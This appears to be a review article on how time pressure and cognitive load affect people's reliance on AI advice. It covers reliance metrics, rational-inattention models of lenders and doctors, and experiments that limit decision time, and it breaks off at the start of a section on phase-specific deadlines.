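# Time Pressure and Inattention in AI-Assisted Decisions, and Whether Instruction Helps

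## How people use AI advice, and what time pressure and mental load change

In AI-assisted decision-making, an AI system supplies a prediction or recommendation and a person makes the final decision. Doctors receive such advice when screening for breast cancer, and lenders receive it when assessing loans. The person may accept, change or ignore the advice. Researchers use "reliance" to mean the degree to which the final decision follows the advice. Reliance describes behaviour and differs from trust, since a customer who distrusts a bank's adviser may still decide that following the advice is the best option available.

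Designers of AI advice systems hope for synergy, meaning that the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. This requires the person to examine both the case and the advice closely enough to tell whether to trust their own judgment or the AI's when the two differ. People at work often have little time, a hard case or other duties. Under these conditions, some may stop examining the case and accept whatever the AI recommends, even when it is wrong, while others may stop reading the advice and gain nothing from it when it is right.

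### One decision from start to finish

An experiment in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) shows the usual laboratory form of an AI-assisted decision. Two hundred people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Participants first read a review without advice, chose an answer and rated their confidence. The AI's prediction then appeared, and they could keep or change their answer before rating their confidence again. Each participant judged 16 reviews, earned 12 cents per correct decision, and got no feedback after two practice reviews.

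Psychologists call this sequence the judge-advisor system, and they first used it to study advice between people. Steyvers and Kumar, in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, describe other arrangements, in which the system shows the advice together with the case, only on request, or after a delay. Some studies they review found that people are more accurate when they first answer unaided, and others found no difference.

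Nearly all experiments on whether people rely on AI appropriately still ask participants for their own answer before showing them the advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found this design in 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed. It makes the effects of time pressure harder to study, because participants who must answer first have to look at the case at least briefly. When the advice is on the screen from the start, a hurried worker can skip looking at the case altogether, and an experiment of the usual kind will probably miss this.

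Over-reliance means following AI advice that is wrong. Under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring AI advice that is right and would have improved the decision. Schemmer and colleagues use a narrower version of both terms, which counts only the cases where the first answer and the advice differ in correctness:

| First answer | AI advice | Final decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct reliance on the AI |
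| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance |

Narrower definitions of over-reliance leave out cases where the AI confirms the person's first answer. When the first answer, the advice and the final answer are all the same, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves. About half of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed use a broader definition, which counts any wrong decision that matches wrong advice as over-reliance. On a hard task, that includes many decisions that would have been wrong without any AI.

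### Measures of reliance

The simplest measure of reliance on AI advice is the agreement fraction, the share of final decisions that match the AI's answer. It includes cases where the person would have given that answer anyway, so many researchers prefer the switch fraction. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) defines this as the number of decisions in which the person switched to the AI's answer, divided by the number in which their first answer differed from the AI's.

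When the answer is a quantity, researchers use the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

The weight of advice measures how far people move from their first estimate toward the advice. Someone who first estimates 40, sees advice of 60 and settles on 50 has moved half the distance, a weight of 0.5. Ignoring the advice gives 0 and adopting it fully gives 1. The measure is undefined if the advice equals the first estimate. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 people, covering advice from other people as well as algorithms. People moved 32% of the way toward the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality.

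The average weight a person gives to advice can hide inattention. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, point out that a mean weight of 0.3 may come from a person who ignores the advice 70% of the time and adopts it completely the other 30%. Someone who reads all the advice and moves a little toward it each time would have the same score.

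These measures also don't account for whether the advice was right. In the pathology experiment of *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), the mean weight of advice was 0.48 without time pressure and 0.54 with it. So on average, the 28 participants in that comparison moved further toward the AI's advice when hurried, but this doesn't show whether their decisions got worse.

Schemmer and colleagues proposed a pair of scores to fill this gap. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers the cases where the person was first wrong and the AI was right, and gives the share in which the person switched. Relative self-reliance (RSR) covers the cases where the person was first right and the AI was wrong, and gives the share in which the person held firm:

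$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{switches to right advice}}{\text{cases: person first wrong, AI right}}$$

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{refusals of wrong advice}}{\text{cases: person first right, AI wrong}}$$

A low RAIR indicates under-reliance and a low RSR indicates over-reliance. Someone who never switches to the AI's answer scores 0% on RAIR and 100% on RSR, so neither score is very informative without the other.

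In the hotel-review experiment, participants who saw advice without an explanation switched to right advice 29.6% of the time (the RAIR) and to wrong advice 28.1% of the time (an RSR of 71.9%). Such similar rates are about what one would expect from people who mostly keep their own answer and cannot tell good advice from bad, though Schemmer and colleagues take the RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. When the AI also highlighted the words behind its prediction, the rates were 38.9% for right advice and 30.6% for wrong advice, a modest sign that participants could tell the two apart.

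All these measures work better for advice that is a label or a number than for a conversation. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, note that a user of a language model may adopt one part of a reply and reject another, and that the model's influence builds up over many turns. *Offloading Score* (2026) proposes a measure for such open-ended work. Its validation study gave 20 people one hour and another 20 four hours to build web applications with any AI tools they liked. The designers treated it as established that time pressure raises reliance, so they expected a valid score to be higher in the one-hour group. A higher score in that group would support the measure, but it would be weak evidence that time pressure raises reliance, because the study's design assumes that it does.

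### Deadlines, queues, hard cases and second tasks

Studies of AI advice use "pressure" to mean several things. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) tested participants on the same kind of hotel reviews under three conditions. In the baseline, participants earned a 50-cent bonus for each correct decision. In the second condition, they also lost 80 cents for each wrong one. In the third, they earned the bonus only if they answered correctly within 30 seconds. Haduong and Smith treat all three as levels or types of performance pressure, but only the third limited time. Even then, the timer ran on into negative numbers, and participants who answered late lost only the bonus. They still worked faster, averaging about 20 seconds per review, compared with 30 in the other conditions.

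The effect of a deadline on a single case may depend on whether it shortens the time before or after the AI's advice arrives. *From 911 to Hospital* (2026), a paper on emergency medical services, cites earlier studies showing that people rely on the AI more when they have less time to look at the case before the advice. Enough time after the advice helps them evaluate it and reduces blind adherence.

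In a queue, no single case has a time limit, but every minute spent on one patient or customer delays the next, so workers have to choose how to divide their time. System load is the rate at which work arrives compared with the rate at which the worker can finish it, and a higher load leaves less time for each case.

People judge hard cases less accurately on their own, and having plenty of time may not help much. In the hotel-review task, unaided participants were right about 55% of the time, barely better than chance. It can therefore be sensible to follow the AI more often on hard cases, and doing so does not by itself show carelessness.

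A second task takes attention away from a case without changing the case or the time available for it. For example, a nurse might answer the phone while reading an automated alert.

Hard cases and second tasks affect how people use AI advice largely through cognitive load, the demand that a task and its surroundings place on working memory. Working memory is the limited store in which a person briefly holds and combines information. The idea of cognitive load comes from research on teaching. *Cognitive Architecture and Instructional Design* (Sweller, van Merrienboer and Paas, 2019) divides it into three parts, including intrinsic and extraneous load. Intrinsic load depends on how complex the material is relative to what the person already knows. A fluent reader takes in the word "characteristics" as one item, while a beginner has to assemble it from many squiggles. Extraneous load comes from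 how the material is presented, for instance when a doctor must match an AI's score in one window to a scan in another.

The third part, germane load, is the working memory a person devotes to the intrinsic part of the task and so to learning. In 1998 Sweller and colleagues treated it as adding to total load. They later dropped that view because experiments showed that total load fell when extraneous load fell, which should not happen if germane load rose to replace it. *Can students benefit from prompting during experimentation?*, a study of biology lessons, reports that more recent work keeps only the intrinsic and extraneous parts.

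Those two are also the more useful ones for AI advice. The advice adds to what people have to read, and so does any explanation attached to it. Steyvers and Kumar warn that too much information can harm decisions, and they suggest that AI systems adjust their level of detail when people are short of time. Help that takes effort to use may leave people with less attention for the case itself.

### A worked example

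Suppose that every case has two possible answers. A person working alone is right in 70% of cases, the AI is right in 80%, and their errors are independent, so that a mistake by one says nothing about the other. Out of 100 cases, on average:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 56 | 14 |
| Person wrong | 24 | 6 |

Always following the AI gives 80 correct decisions. Choosing the right answer whenever either the person or the AI has it gives 56 + 14 + 24 = 94, because both are wrong in the other six cases.

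That 94% is a ceiling that is hard to reach. The person and the AI disagree in 38 cases, and the AI is right in 24 of them, or 63%. A person who settles less than 63% of the disagreements correctly would do better to follow the AI every time. Tossing a coin over each disagreement would give an overall accuracy of 75%.

Now suppose that the person can judge perfectly which answer is right, but has time to do so for only half the cases, chosen at random. Those cases come out at 94%. The total depends on what happens to the rest:

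| What the person does without a check | Accuracy on unchecked cases | Overall accuracy | Errors added per 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the AI's answer | 80% | 87% | 7, all over-reliance |
| Keeps their own guess | 70% | 82% | 12, all under-reliance |

The first row is neglect of the case. The person accepts the advice without looking at the case, and loses half of the 14 cases in which their own judgement would have corrected the AI. The second row is neglect of the advice. The person forms a view without consulting the AI, and loses half of the 24 cases in which it would have corrected them. The two scores distinguish these failures. Measured against the answers the person would have given alone, neglect of the case produces a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of 50%, while neglect of the advice produces a RAIR of 50% and an RSR of 100%. A warning to be more sceptical of the AI might help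 the first person, but it would not help the second, who already ignores the advice.

Both totals are above 80%, so even a rushed pair shows synergy under these generous assumptions. Accepting unchecked advice is the better default here because this AI is more accurate than this person. Relying more on the AI under time pressure can therefore be a reasonable use of scarce attention. The theory of rational inattention formalizes this idea as a tradeoff between the benefit of information and the effort of processing it. If the person were 80% accurate and the AI 70%, the person's own guess would be the better default.

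The weakest part of the example is its assumption that the AI's errors are independent of the person's. Steyvers and Kumar note that the errors of real AI systems correlate somewhat with people's errors, while those in simulated advice often don't. In the extreme case, where the person also gets all 20 of the AI's missed cases wrong, the ceiling drops from 94% to 80%, and checking the AI's advice is no more accurate than following it.

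Most of the experiments in this field also used advisers much weaker than the AI of late 2026. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, the typical study tested a model that predicts a single label. Seven of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed simulated the AI. Schemmer and colleagues, and later Haduong and Smith, used a simple text classifier with 86% accuracy, but chose reviews for it to classify so that half of the advice participants saw was wrong. Scepticism is far more useful in such a test than it would be with the same classifier in ordinary use.

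Better AI makes fewer mistakes, but each may be harder to catch. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that errors get harder to detect as outputs become more convincing. Even without that effect, errors may be harder to catch because they make up a smaller share of the cases where the person and the AI disagree. If the AI in the example were 98% accurate and the person still 70% accurate, they would disagree in about 31 cases out of 100, and the AI would be right in roughly 95% of those. Perfect checking would raise accuracy only from 98% to 99.4%, and the person would have to pick out one or two bad recommendations among about thirty that contradict their own view.

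## Mathematical models of a person with limited attention

In the worked example above, a person had time to check half the cases, and those cases were picked at random. At work, people choose which cases to examine and how closely. The theory of rational inattention, which began with the economist Christopher Sims's model of people with limited capacity to process information, describes how they make that choice. *Human and Machine* (Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt, 2024) applies the theory to decisions made with AI advice.

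### The price of attention

In their model each case is either good or bad, and the person has to say which. A correct decision is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. The person's prior belief, μ, is the probability they assign to a case being good before looking at it. For a lender who knows that 30% of loan applications are good, μ is 0.3.

Examining an application reduces the lender's uncertainty. The model measures uncertainty by entropy, which for a probability p is

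$$H(p) = -p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

Entropy is zero when the lender is certain and reaches its maximum of 0.693 when the two answers are equally likely. The model subtracts λ from the lender's payoff for each unit of entropy that the examination removes on average. This deduction doesn't depend on how the lender examines the documents, so the lender may read them in any order, skim some and study others, and stop at any point. The model represents time pressure and multitasking as a higher λ because they make it harder to reduce uncertainty.

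The best policy is to keep examining until the odds in favour of one answer reach e^(1/λ) to 1, and then to decide. At λ = 0.5 that means odds of about 7.4 to 1, while at λ = 2 the lender settles for 1.65 to 1. As probabilities, the two stopping points are

$$\underline{\mu}=\frac{1}{e^{1/\lambda}+1}, \qquad \overline{\mu}=\frac{e^{1/\lambda}}{e^{1/\lambda}+1}$$

If the prior lies outside these bounds, the lender decides without opening the file. If it lies between them, the lender examines the case until the belief reaches one of them, approving at the upper bound and rejecting at the lower. Either decision is right with a probability equal to the upper bound. The effort required is λ[H(μ) − H(upper bound)]. Within the bounds, accuracy therefore doesn't depend on the prior. The lender judges an application that looks like a toss-up as accurately as one that looks doubtful from the start,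 but has to do more work to get there.

A higher λ pulls the bounds together, so a hurried lender decides more cases without reading them. In the model, the lender neglects these cases deliberately, to save attention. *Queue & AI* (2026) derives a similar rule for someone who reviews AI-written drafts while others wait. The reviewer's best choice is to make no effort when the risk of error is below a cut-off, and congestion raises that cut-off by making the reviewer's time more valuable. This is worst when busy periods also bring riskier drafts, because the reviewer then approves more drafts unchecked even though more of them need attention.

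### A lender with and without the AI

In the model by Boyacı and colleagues, a case is good only if two separate sources of information are both positive. The AI reads one of them without error, and this takes no effort from the person. Suppose a loan is good only if the applicant has both sound finances and a workable business plan. The AI reads the finances but has no information about the plan. Finances are sound in 60% of applications, and half of those applicants also have a workable plan, so 30% of applications are good loans.

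A negative reading settles the case, because no loan with bad finances is good. A positive reading raises the lender's belief from 0.3 to 0.5. The formulas that Boyacı and colleagues derive then give the following results at three prices of attention:

| | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, lender alone | 88.1% | 73.1% | 70.0% |
| Accuracy with the AI | 92.8% | 83.9% | 77.3% |
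| Effort cost, lender alone | 0.123 | 0.029 | 0 |
| Effort cost with the AI | 0.098 | 0.067 | 0.036 |
| Bad loans approved, lender alone | 2.8% | 1.8% | 0% |
| Bad loans approved with the AI | 3.6% | 8.1% | 11.3% |
| Good loans rejected, lender alone | 9.1% | 25.1% | 30.0% |
| Good loans rejected with the AI | 3.6% | 8.1% | 11.3% |

(Both kinds of error are shares of all cases, and an effort cost of 0.1 is a tenth of the value of one correct decision.)

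With λ at 0.5 the lender has time to read. The AI disposes of 40% of the applications for free, so total effort falls.

At λ = 2 the lower bound is 37.8%. The prior of 30% lies below it, so a lender working alone rejects every application unread, which is right 70% of the time but misses every good loan. A positive reading from the AI raises the chance that the loan is good to 50%, which makes a short look at the application worthwhile despite the effort. The lender stops at odds of 1.65 to 1 and is right 62% of the time. The AI's input has therefore raised the lender's effort from zero and left a harder question than the original one. It also leads to some bad approvals, which were impossible when the lender rejected every application.

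Accuracy rises in every column, and Boyacı and colleagues prove that it can never fall in this model. The AI never increases missed good cases either, but it can increase bad approvals, and does in all three columns. The AI's readings were all correct, so these bad approvals are not over-reliance. A bank that tracked only its bad loans would see them rise after it introduced the AI and might well blame careless staff, even though the hurried staff were reading more than before. In an extension with unequal stakes, Boyacı and colleagues find that the AI raises false positives over a wider range of beliefs when spotting bad cases matters more. A cautious person without the AI approves very little, so approvals, including mistaken ones, have more room to rise.

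More pressure does not always make the AI more useful. In this example, the gain in accuracy is largest, at 12 percentage points, when λ is about 1.18, which is exactly the value at which the unaided lender stops reading. When λ is lower, the lender gets most cases right without the AI. When λ is much higher, and attention is scarcer, the lender can no longer follow up the positive readings, and accuracy with the AI falls back toward the 70% achieved by rejecting every application.

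### An AI that makes mistakes

The assumption that matters most is that the AI is never wrong. It rules out over-reliance by construction. Boyacı and colleagues relax it by letting the AI wrongly flag a share f of bad cases as good and miss a share m of good ones. After positive advice, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives a belief of

$$\mu^{+}=\frac{(1-m)\,\mu}{(1-m)\,\mu+f\,(1-\mu)}$$

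A similar expression covers negative advice, and the rest of the analysis carries over. Accuracy still never falls, provided the person knows f and m, but it may not rise. If the belief stays between the two bounds whether the advice is positive or negative, the person makes exactly as many errors as before, and the only benefit is saved effort.

In one example, an AI is right 80% of the time on a pool split evenly between good and bad. A lender with λ at about 0.46 is 90% accurate with or without the AI, but using it lowers the effort cost from 0.168 to 0.080. A busier lender, with λ at 1.18, would be 70% accurate alone and does best by accepting every recommendation, which gives 80% accuracy. Neither case shows synergy. The earlier example reached 94% only because it assumed that checking took no effort.

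In the same example, over-reliance grows with pressure. The 90% lender overrules the AI in one case out of eight. As λ rises, the lender overrules it less often, and from about 0.72 upward never does, so all the AI's mistakes go through. Given λ, the lender is doing nothing wrong. If λ is high because a manager has set tight deadlines, the manager has in effect chosen the amount of over-reliance.

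*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) reaches a harsher version of this result by giving workers a fixed budget of time and attention instead of a price. Some workers in that model would prefer to avoid the AI, but doing the task by hand no longer fits their budget. Checking the AI's output is unattractive to them, so they hand the work over to it, whether or not that serves their employer.

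### Mistrust, and fixed ways of looking

People may also believe an AI less than they should. Boyacı and colleagues model this in another extension, where the person's belief moves only a fraction of the way from the prior to the belief that full trust would justify. Expected accuracy, by the person's own reckoning, still never falls at any level of trust, but the effort goes to different cases. Suppose a lender with λ at 1 thinks that 80% of applicants are good and therefore approves them all without reading their files. If the lender fully trusted the AI, a negative reading would lead straight to a rejection. With half trust, the same reading leaves the belief at 0.4, well inside the bounds, so the lender has to open the file. This mistrust takes up time, especially when the AI contradicts a confident person.

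The assumption of fully flexible attention does more to protect the result. Boyacı and colleagues show this themselves with a person who can only buy ready-made tests, each correct 70% of the time and each costing 0.1. Someone who starts at 50% buys one test and ends up 70% accurate. Now a free, perfectly accurate AI gives its reading first. Five times out of six the reading is positive and moves the belief to 60%. Another test would raise accuracy from 60% to 70%, which only just covers its price, so the person stops. The sixth time, the reading settles the case. Overall accuracy is

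$$\tfrac{5}{6}\times 0.6+\tfrac{1}{6}\times 1 = 0.667$$

The free, truthful information has made a correct decision 3.3 percentage points less likely. Boyacı and colleagues regard this as a reason to reject the model with fixed tests, since they do not find it credible that such information should make decisions worse. That seems too quick, because much professional checking does come in fixed units: a doctor orders the scan or doesn't, and a loan officer phones the employer or doesn't. The person in the example is also better off by their own accounting, with 0.667 and no test rather than 0.6 (0.7 minus 0.1 for the test), although anyone who cares only about the decision is worse off.

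### When advice ends the search too early

Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) study this gap between what suits the decision maker and what produces good decisions in *Does AI Help or Harm?* Their model keeps attention fully flexible but allows any number of states, actions and payoffs, and a broad family of costs that includes the entropy cost. The person still maximizes the value of the decision minus the effort, but Chen and colleagues score only the decision, on the grounds that effort is often private and hard for others to observe.

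Their general test plots a curve showing how good the final decision will be for each belief a person might start from, once the person has searched as much as seems worthwhile. Advice replaces the starting belief with one of several possible beliefs, which average out to the original. If the curve is convex, shaped like a bowl, the average quality over the new beliefs is never below the original value, so no advice can do harm. If the curve bulges upward anywhere, some piece of advice with just two possible messages will make decisions worse.

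Chen and colleagues prove that the curve is always convex when there are only two states, so the reassuring result of Boyacı and colleagues holds far beyond their set-up. With three states, the result can fail. In the smallest example, a doctor must decide whether to treat a patient. Treatment is worth 3 for a severe patient, 1 for a low-risk patient and −3 for a patient with a contraindication, a condition that makes the treatment dangerous. Of the patients, 10% are severe, 30% are low-risk and 60% have a contraindication. The model subtracts 1 for effort per unit of entropy.

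Without AI, the doctor investigates, and the optimal policy is to treat about 86% of the severe patients, 44% of the low-risk ones and just over 1% of the contraindicated ones. Average decision quality is 0.364. With an AI that identifies every severe patient without error, the doctor treats those patients at once. Two-thirds of the remaining patients are contraindicated, and treating the low-risk ones would gain little, so further investigation isn't worth the effort and the doctor treats none of them. Average quality falls to 0.300, a loss of 17.6%.

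Before the AI, the need to find severe patients justified an investigation that also identified many low-risk patients who would benefit. Once the AI took over the valuable part of the search, the rest was no longer worth the doctor's effort. The doctor saves effort worth 0.244 and is better off overall, but the low-risk patients are worse off, even though the AI made no mistake and the doctor misread nothing.

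AI advice can do this kind of harm only to someone who would otherwise have searched. If the penalty for effort in the same example were doubled, the unaided doctor would investigate so little that decision quality would be only about 0.06, and the same AI would raise it to 0.30. Time pressure can therefore have opposing effects, because it makes people quicker to stop looking after they see advice, but it also means they would have looked less without it. In this example, the AI harms people with a moderate amount of time and helps those with almost none.

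A second mechanism, which Chen and colleagues call attention dilution, requires at least four categories when the task is to name the right one and effort has an entropy cost. Their example is triage, the sorting of patients by urgency. Correctly identifying a case in any of three serious categories earns 30 points, and correctly identifying a routine case earns 5. Although 62% of cases are routine, the unaided person never uses that label, because guessing any one of the serious categories earns more points on average. An AI message that a case is probably routine shifts the person toward the routine label, and they put less work into telling the serious categories apart. Quality falls by only 0.6%, so the example is better evidence that the effect can exist than that it matters much.

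As AI advice becomes more informative, decisions can get worse before they get better, because weak advice can stop people from searching before it is good enough to replace the search. Chen and colleagues show that wherever harmful advice exists, they can construct a path of steadily more informative advice that has this effect. Making advice easier to read can also make decisions worse in the same way. They recommend that organisations record how often staff order follow-up tests, open records or verify an answer, as well as what staff decide. In the treatment example, a hospital that counted only missed severe cases would see the advice as a complete success.

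Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* presents a related model in which people have less reason to stay attentive when the AI is better, and tests it on professional recruiters.

### Learning how good the AI is

All these models assume that the person knows how reliable the AI is. People usually have to learn this by using it, and de Véricourt and Gurkan (2023), in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, ask whether they can. They consider a doctor who repeatedly decides whether to perform a biopsy, with an AI's recommendation available. The AI is either better or worse than the doctor, who doesn't know which. A biopsy reveals whether the patient was ill. Without one, nobody finds out, so the doctor learns nothing about the AI from that patient. De Véricourt and Gurkan call this verification bias.

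Suppose that one patient in ten is ill. A better AI flags 90% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones, a worse AI flags 80% and 20%, and the accuracy of the doctor's own judgment falls between the two. The doctor has the better AI, has come to believe this, and performs a biopsy whenever it flags someone. Among 1,000 patients, it flags 90 who are ill and 90 who are healthy.

After each biopsy, the doctor considers how likely each kind of AI would have been to flag that patient. If the patient is ill, the odds that the AI is the better kind rise slightly, by a ratio of 90 to 80. A healthy patient halves those odds, because the better AI is half as likely to flag one (10 to 20). When equal numbers of flagged patients are ill and healthy, the doctor's confidence in the AI falls, even though it is performing just as a better AI should. The 810 healthy patients it correctly left unflagged would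 have restored that confidence, but the doctor never learns that they were healthy.

Eventually the doctor starts to overrule the AI and performs biopsies on personal judgment. Some of these biopsies are on patients the AI had cleared, so they reveal its correct clearances and the doctor's confidence in it recovers. Then the cycle starts again. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that the cycle never ends if the AI is better than the doctor and cases that need action are rare enough, which with the numbers above means up to about 40% of patients.

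The doctor can also make the opposite mistake and trust the AI too much. In this model, that can happen when the AI is worse than the doctor and more than about 60% of cases need action. Most biopsies then confirm the AI's flag, even if the AI is mediocre. The doctor's confidence in the AI can rise until the doctor always follows it, and then never finds out about the ill patients it misses. Whether the doctor ends up with the right belief about the AI depends on chance in the early cases.

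Part of this failure comes from the way the doctor reasons. Half of the flagged patients turned out to be ill, and with the worse AI it would have been fewer than a third. A doctor who compared those rates would reach the right answer from the same biopsies. The model therefore describes people who judge each outcome as it comes, which is probably how most people learn at work. It does not show that they lack the information they need. In ESMT Berlin's *Machines can make better decisions than humans* (2023), De Véricourt draws the modest conclusion that mistrust of machines may not be the only reason professionals override an algorithm. The model does not include time pressure, but a clinic too busy to follow up many patients would leave its doctors with even fewer outcomes to learn from.

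### How far the models describe real people

Experiments support the central idea of rational inattention better than they support its formulas. *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention* (Dean and Neligh, 2023) found that people are more attentive when more is at stake. However, their responses did not fit an attention cost proportional to entropy. A more general version of the model, in which some states are harder to tell apart than others, fitted better. A figure such as the 37.8% cut-off for opening a loan file is therefore an illustration, not a forecast. The two-state result of Chen and colleagues is more secure because it doesn't depend on the entropy cost.

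The models also assume that people combine the advice with their own knowledge by Bayes' rule, but the evidence supports this assumption less well. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, gave professional radiologists AI predictions and found no improvement on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own judgments, although both were based partly on the same images.

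Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, study this second error in a model that places no limit on attention. People who count shared evidence twice become too sure of it. They still benefit from the AI's advice if it draws on mostly different evidence. If the overlap is moderate, a weak AI makes their decisions worse and only a strong one helps. If the person already has nearly all of the AI's information, advice never helps, and the choice is between letting the person decide and letting the AI decide. Advice can do harm even without a deadline, so an experiment that finds harm from AI advice under time pressure does not by itself show that inattention caused it.

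An online fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found both failures together. People put in less effort when the AI was confident, as the theory predicts, but they also moved too little toward its predictions, mainly because they overestimated the precision of their own judgment. They did not rely on the AI enough to make up for their reduced effort, a combination that no model of a perfectly rational reasoner produces.

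Neglect of the advice is harder for these models to capture, because most of them assume that taking in the advice requires no effort. Chen and colleagues include the effort of interpreting it. When extracting a unit of information takes more effort from the advice than from the case itself, the best policy is to leave the advice unread. Whether a hurried person neglects the case or the advice therefore depends on which becomes relatively harder to interpret, and a deadline may well make both harder. The theory provides no way to convert a 30-second limit or a ringing phone into separate values of λ, the effort per unit of information, for the case and the advice.

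## Experiments that limit the time for a decision

A time limit generally makes people rely more on an AI and follow more of its mistakes if they see its advice before forming a view, as researchers usually expect. If they answer for themselves first, a time limit can instead make them keep their answer, even against good advice. The models of limited attention don't specify whether a hurried person neglects the case or the advice, and in these experiments that depends largely on which the person sees first.

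### Advice on the screen from the start

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) asked online participants to prescribe medicines to sick aliens. Each alien had a list of symptoms and its own rules, such as one prescribing tranquilizers for thirst, bloating, migraine and low blood pressure together. Participants had to chain the rules to find the medicine that accounted for the most symptoms. The best medicine scored 1, a correct but second-best one 0.5 and a wrong one 0. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%, so a participant who always copied it would have averaged 0.70.

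In the larger of two experiments, 316 people treated as many aliens as they could in 20 minutes. Some worked without a timer, while the rest saw one timer for the whole session and another that recommended 60 seconds per alien, turned red at zero and then counted into negative numbers. One group had no AI, one saw the AI's recommendation together with the puzzle, one saw it only after giving an answer, and one got a random mixture of the three. Over-reliance is defined broadly here, as the share of flawed recommendations (wrong or second-best) that the participant's answer matched.

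| | Accuracy: no clock / clock | Seconds per puzzle: no clock / clock | Over-reliance: no clock / clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.66 / 0.51 | 86 / 44 | – |
| Advice with the puzzle | 0.77 / 0.74 | 76 / 41 | 41% / 59% |
| Advice after a first answer | 0.79 / 0.76 | 79 / 55 | 36% / 44% |
| Mixture | 0.73 / 0.73 | 76 / 54 | 50% / 44% |

When the advice came with the puzzle, time pressure raised over-reliance by 18 percentage points (p = 0.008), but accuracy fell by only 3 points. Four in ten recommendations were flawed, so people copied about seven more flawed recommendations per hundred puzzles, and half of the flawed recommendations still earned half marks. In a task where every flawed recommendation was completely wrong, the same rise in over-reliance would have reduced accuracy more.

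The timed participants also got through puzzles much faster. At these average speeds, a participant would complete about 16 puzzles in 20 minutes without the clock, earning roughly 12 points and losing 4, and about 29 with it, earning roughly 22 and losing 8. Whether this is a good exchange depends on how bad a mistake is compared with a delay. The AI also helped the timed participants more, because those without it did so much worse under the clock. Seeing the advice with the puzzle raised accuracy by 11 percentage points in the untimed groups and 23 in the timed ones.

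An earlier experiment by the same team, with 159 people, found no reliable increase in over-reliance. Participants alternated between timed and untimed blocks of five minutes, and those who saw the advice with the puzzle matched 51% of flawed recommendations in untimed blocks and 56% in timed ones (p = 0.13). After a timed block, people kept up the pace when the clock was gone, which made the two conditions harder to compare. Other experiments that test the same people with and without a clock may understate the effect of a deadline for the same reason.

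*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) reports the pathology experiment that *Stuck on Suggestions* analyses. The participants were 28 pathology professionals, more than half of them with over 15 years of experience. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate beside each image. For half of the images in each round, a bar counted down ten seconds, and the image blurred after 7.5 seconds. Participants could still answer after the time ran out.

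The second round produced 560 assisted assessments, half of them timed. Rosbach and colleagues measured alignment with the advice as

$$\text{alignment}=\frac{|\text{assisted}-\text{unaided}|}{|\text{assisted}-\text{AI}|+|\text{assisted}-\text{unaided}|}$$

where each term is an estimate of the same image. A value of 0 means that the assisted estimate equals the unaided one, and 1 means that it equals the AI's. Average alignment was 0.49 without the clock and 0.55 with it.

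The difference is probably not due to chance. Rosbach and colleagues report p = 0.005 from a one-tailed test, which checks only for a change in the expected direction. The usual two-tailed test on the same figures gives a p-value of about 0.01, and the 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from roughly 0.02 to 0.10. The test rightly compares each person's two averages, because the 560 assessments came from only 28 people and are not independent. The effect is fairly well established for this group, but its size could be anywhere from trivial to substantial.

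A bigger worry is that the measure can count a move away from the AI's advice as alignment with it. Suppose a pathologist estimates 40% alone, and two weeks later ignores the AI's figure of 30% and estimates 50%. The formula gives an alignment of 0.33. Estimates made in ten seconds may vary more from one occasion to the next, which would raise the score without any extra reliance. In a separate regression in *Stuck on Suggestions* that accounts for direction, the AI's figure also had more influence under time pressure, so variability is unlikely to explain the whole increase. The participants' own estimates still had slightly more influence than the AI's, with or without time pressure.

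Participants under time pressure also moved closer to advice that disagreed with them. Rosbach and colleagues looked at cases in which the person and the AI both erred in the same direction. For every 10 points between the AI's figure and the person's unaided estimate, the final answer stayed 6.5 points away from the AI's figure without a time limit and 5.6 points away with one. The researchers had expected time pressure to strengthen people's preference for advice that matched their own mistakes, but it seems to have weakened that preference.

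How much harm this did is less clear. *Stuck on Suggestions* reports that the AI improved accuracy overall and made up for some of the accuracy that unaided estimates lost under time pressure. Wrong advice turned a correct unaided estimate into a wrong one at a rate of about 7%. This happened no more often under time pressure, but the resulting errors were larger.

### Advice that arrives after a first answer

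A single deadline for the whole decision shortens both the time to study the case and the time to reconsider after seeing the advice. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, limited the two separately. Participants worked on spatial reasoning and count estimation problems. They had a limited time to observe each problem and answer without the AI, then a limited time to consider the AI's suggestion and give a final answer.

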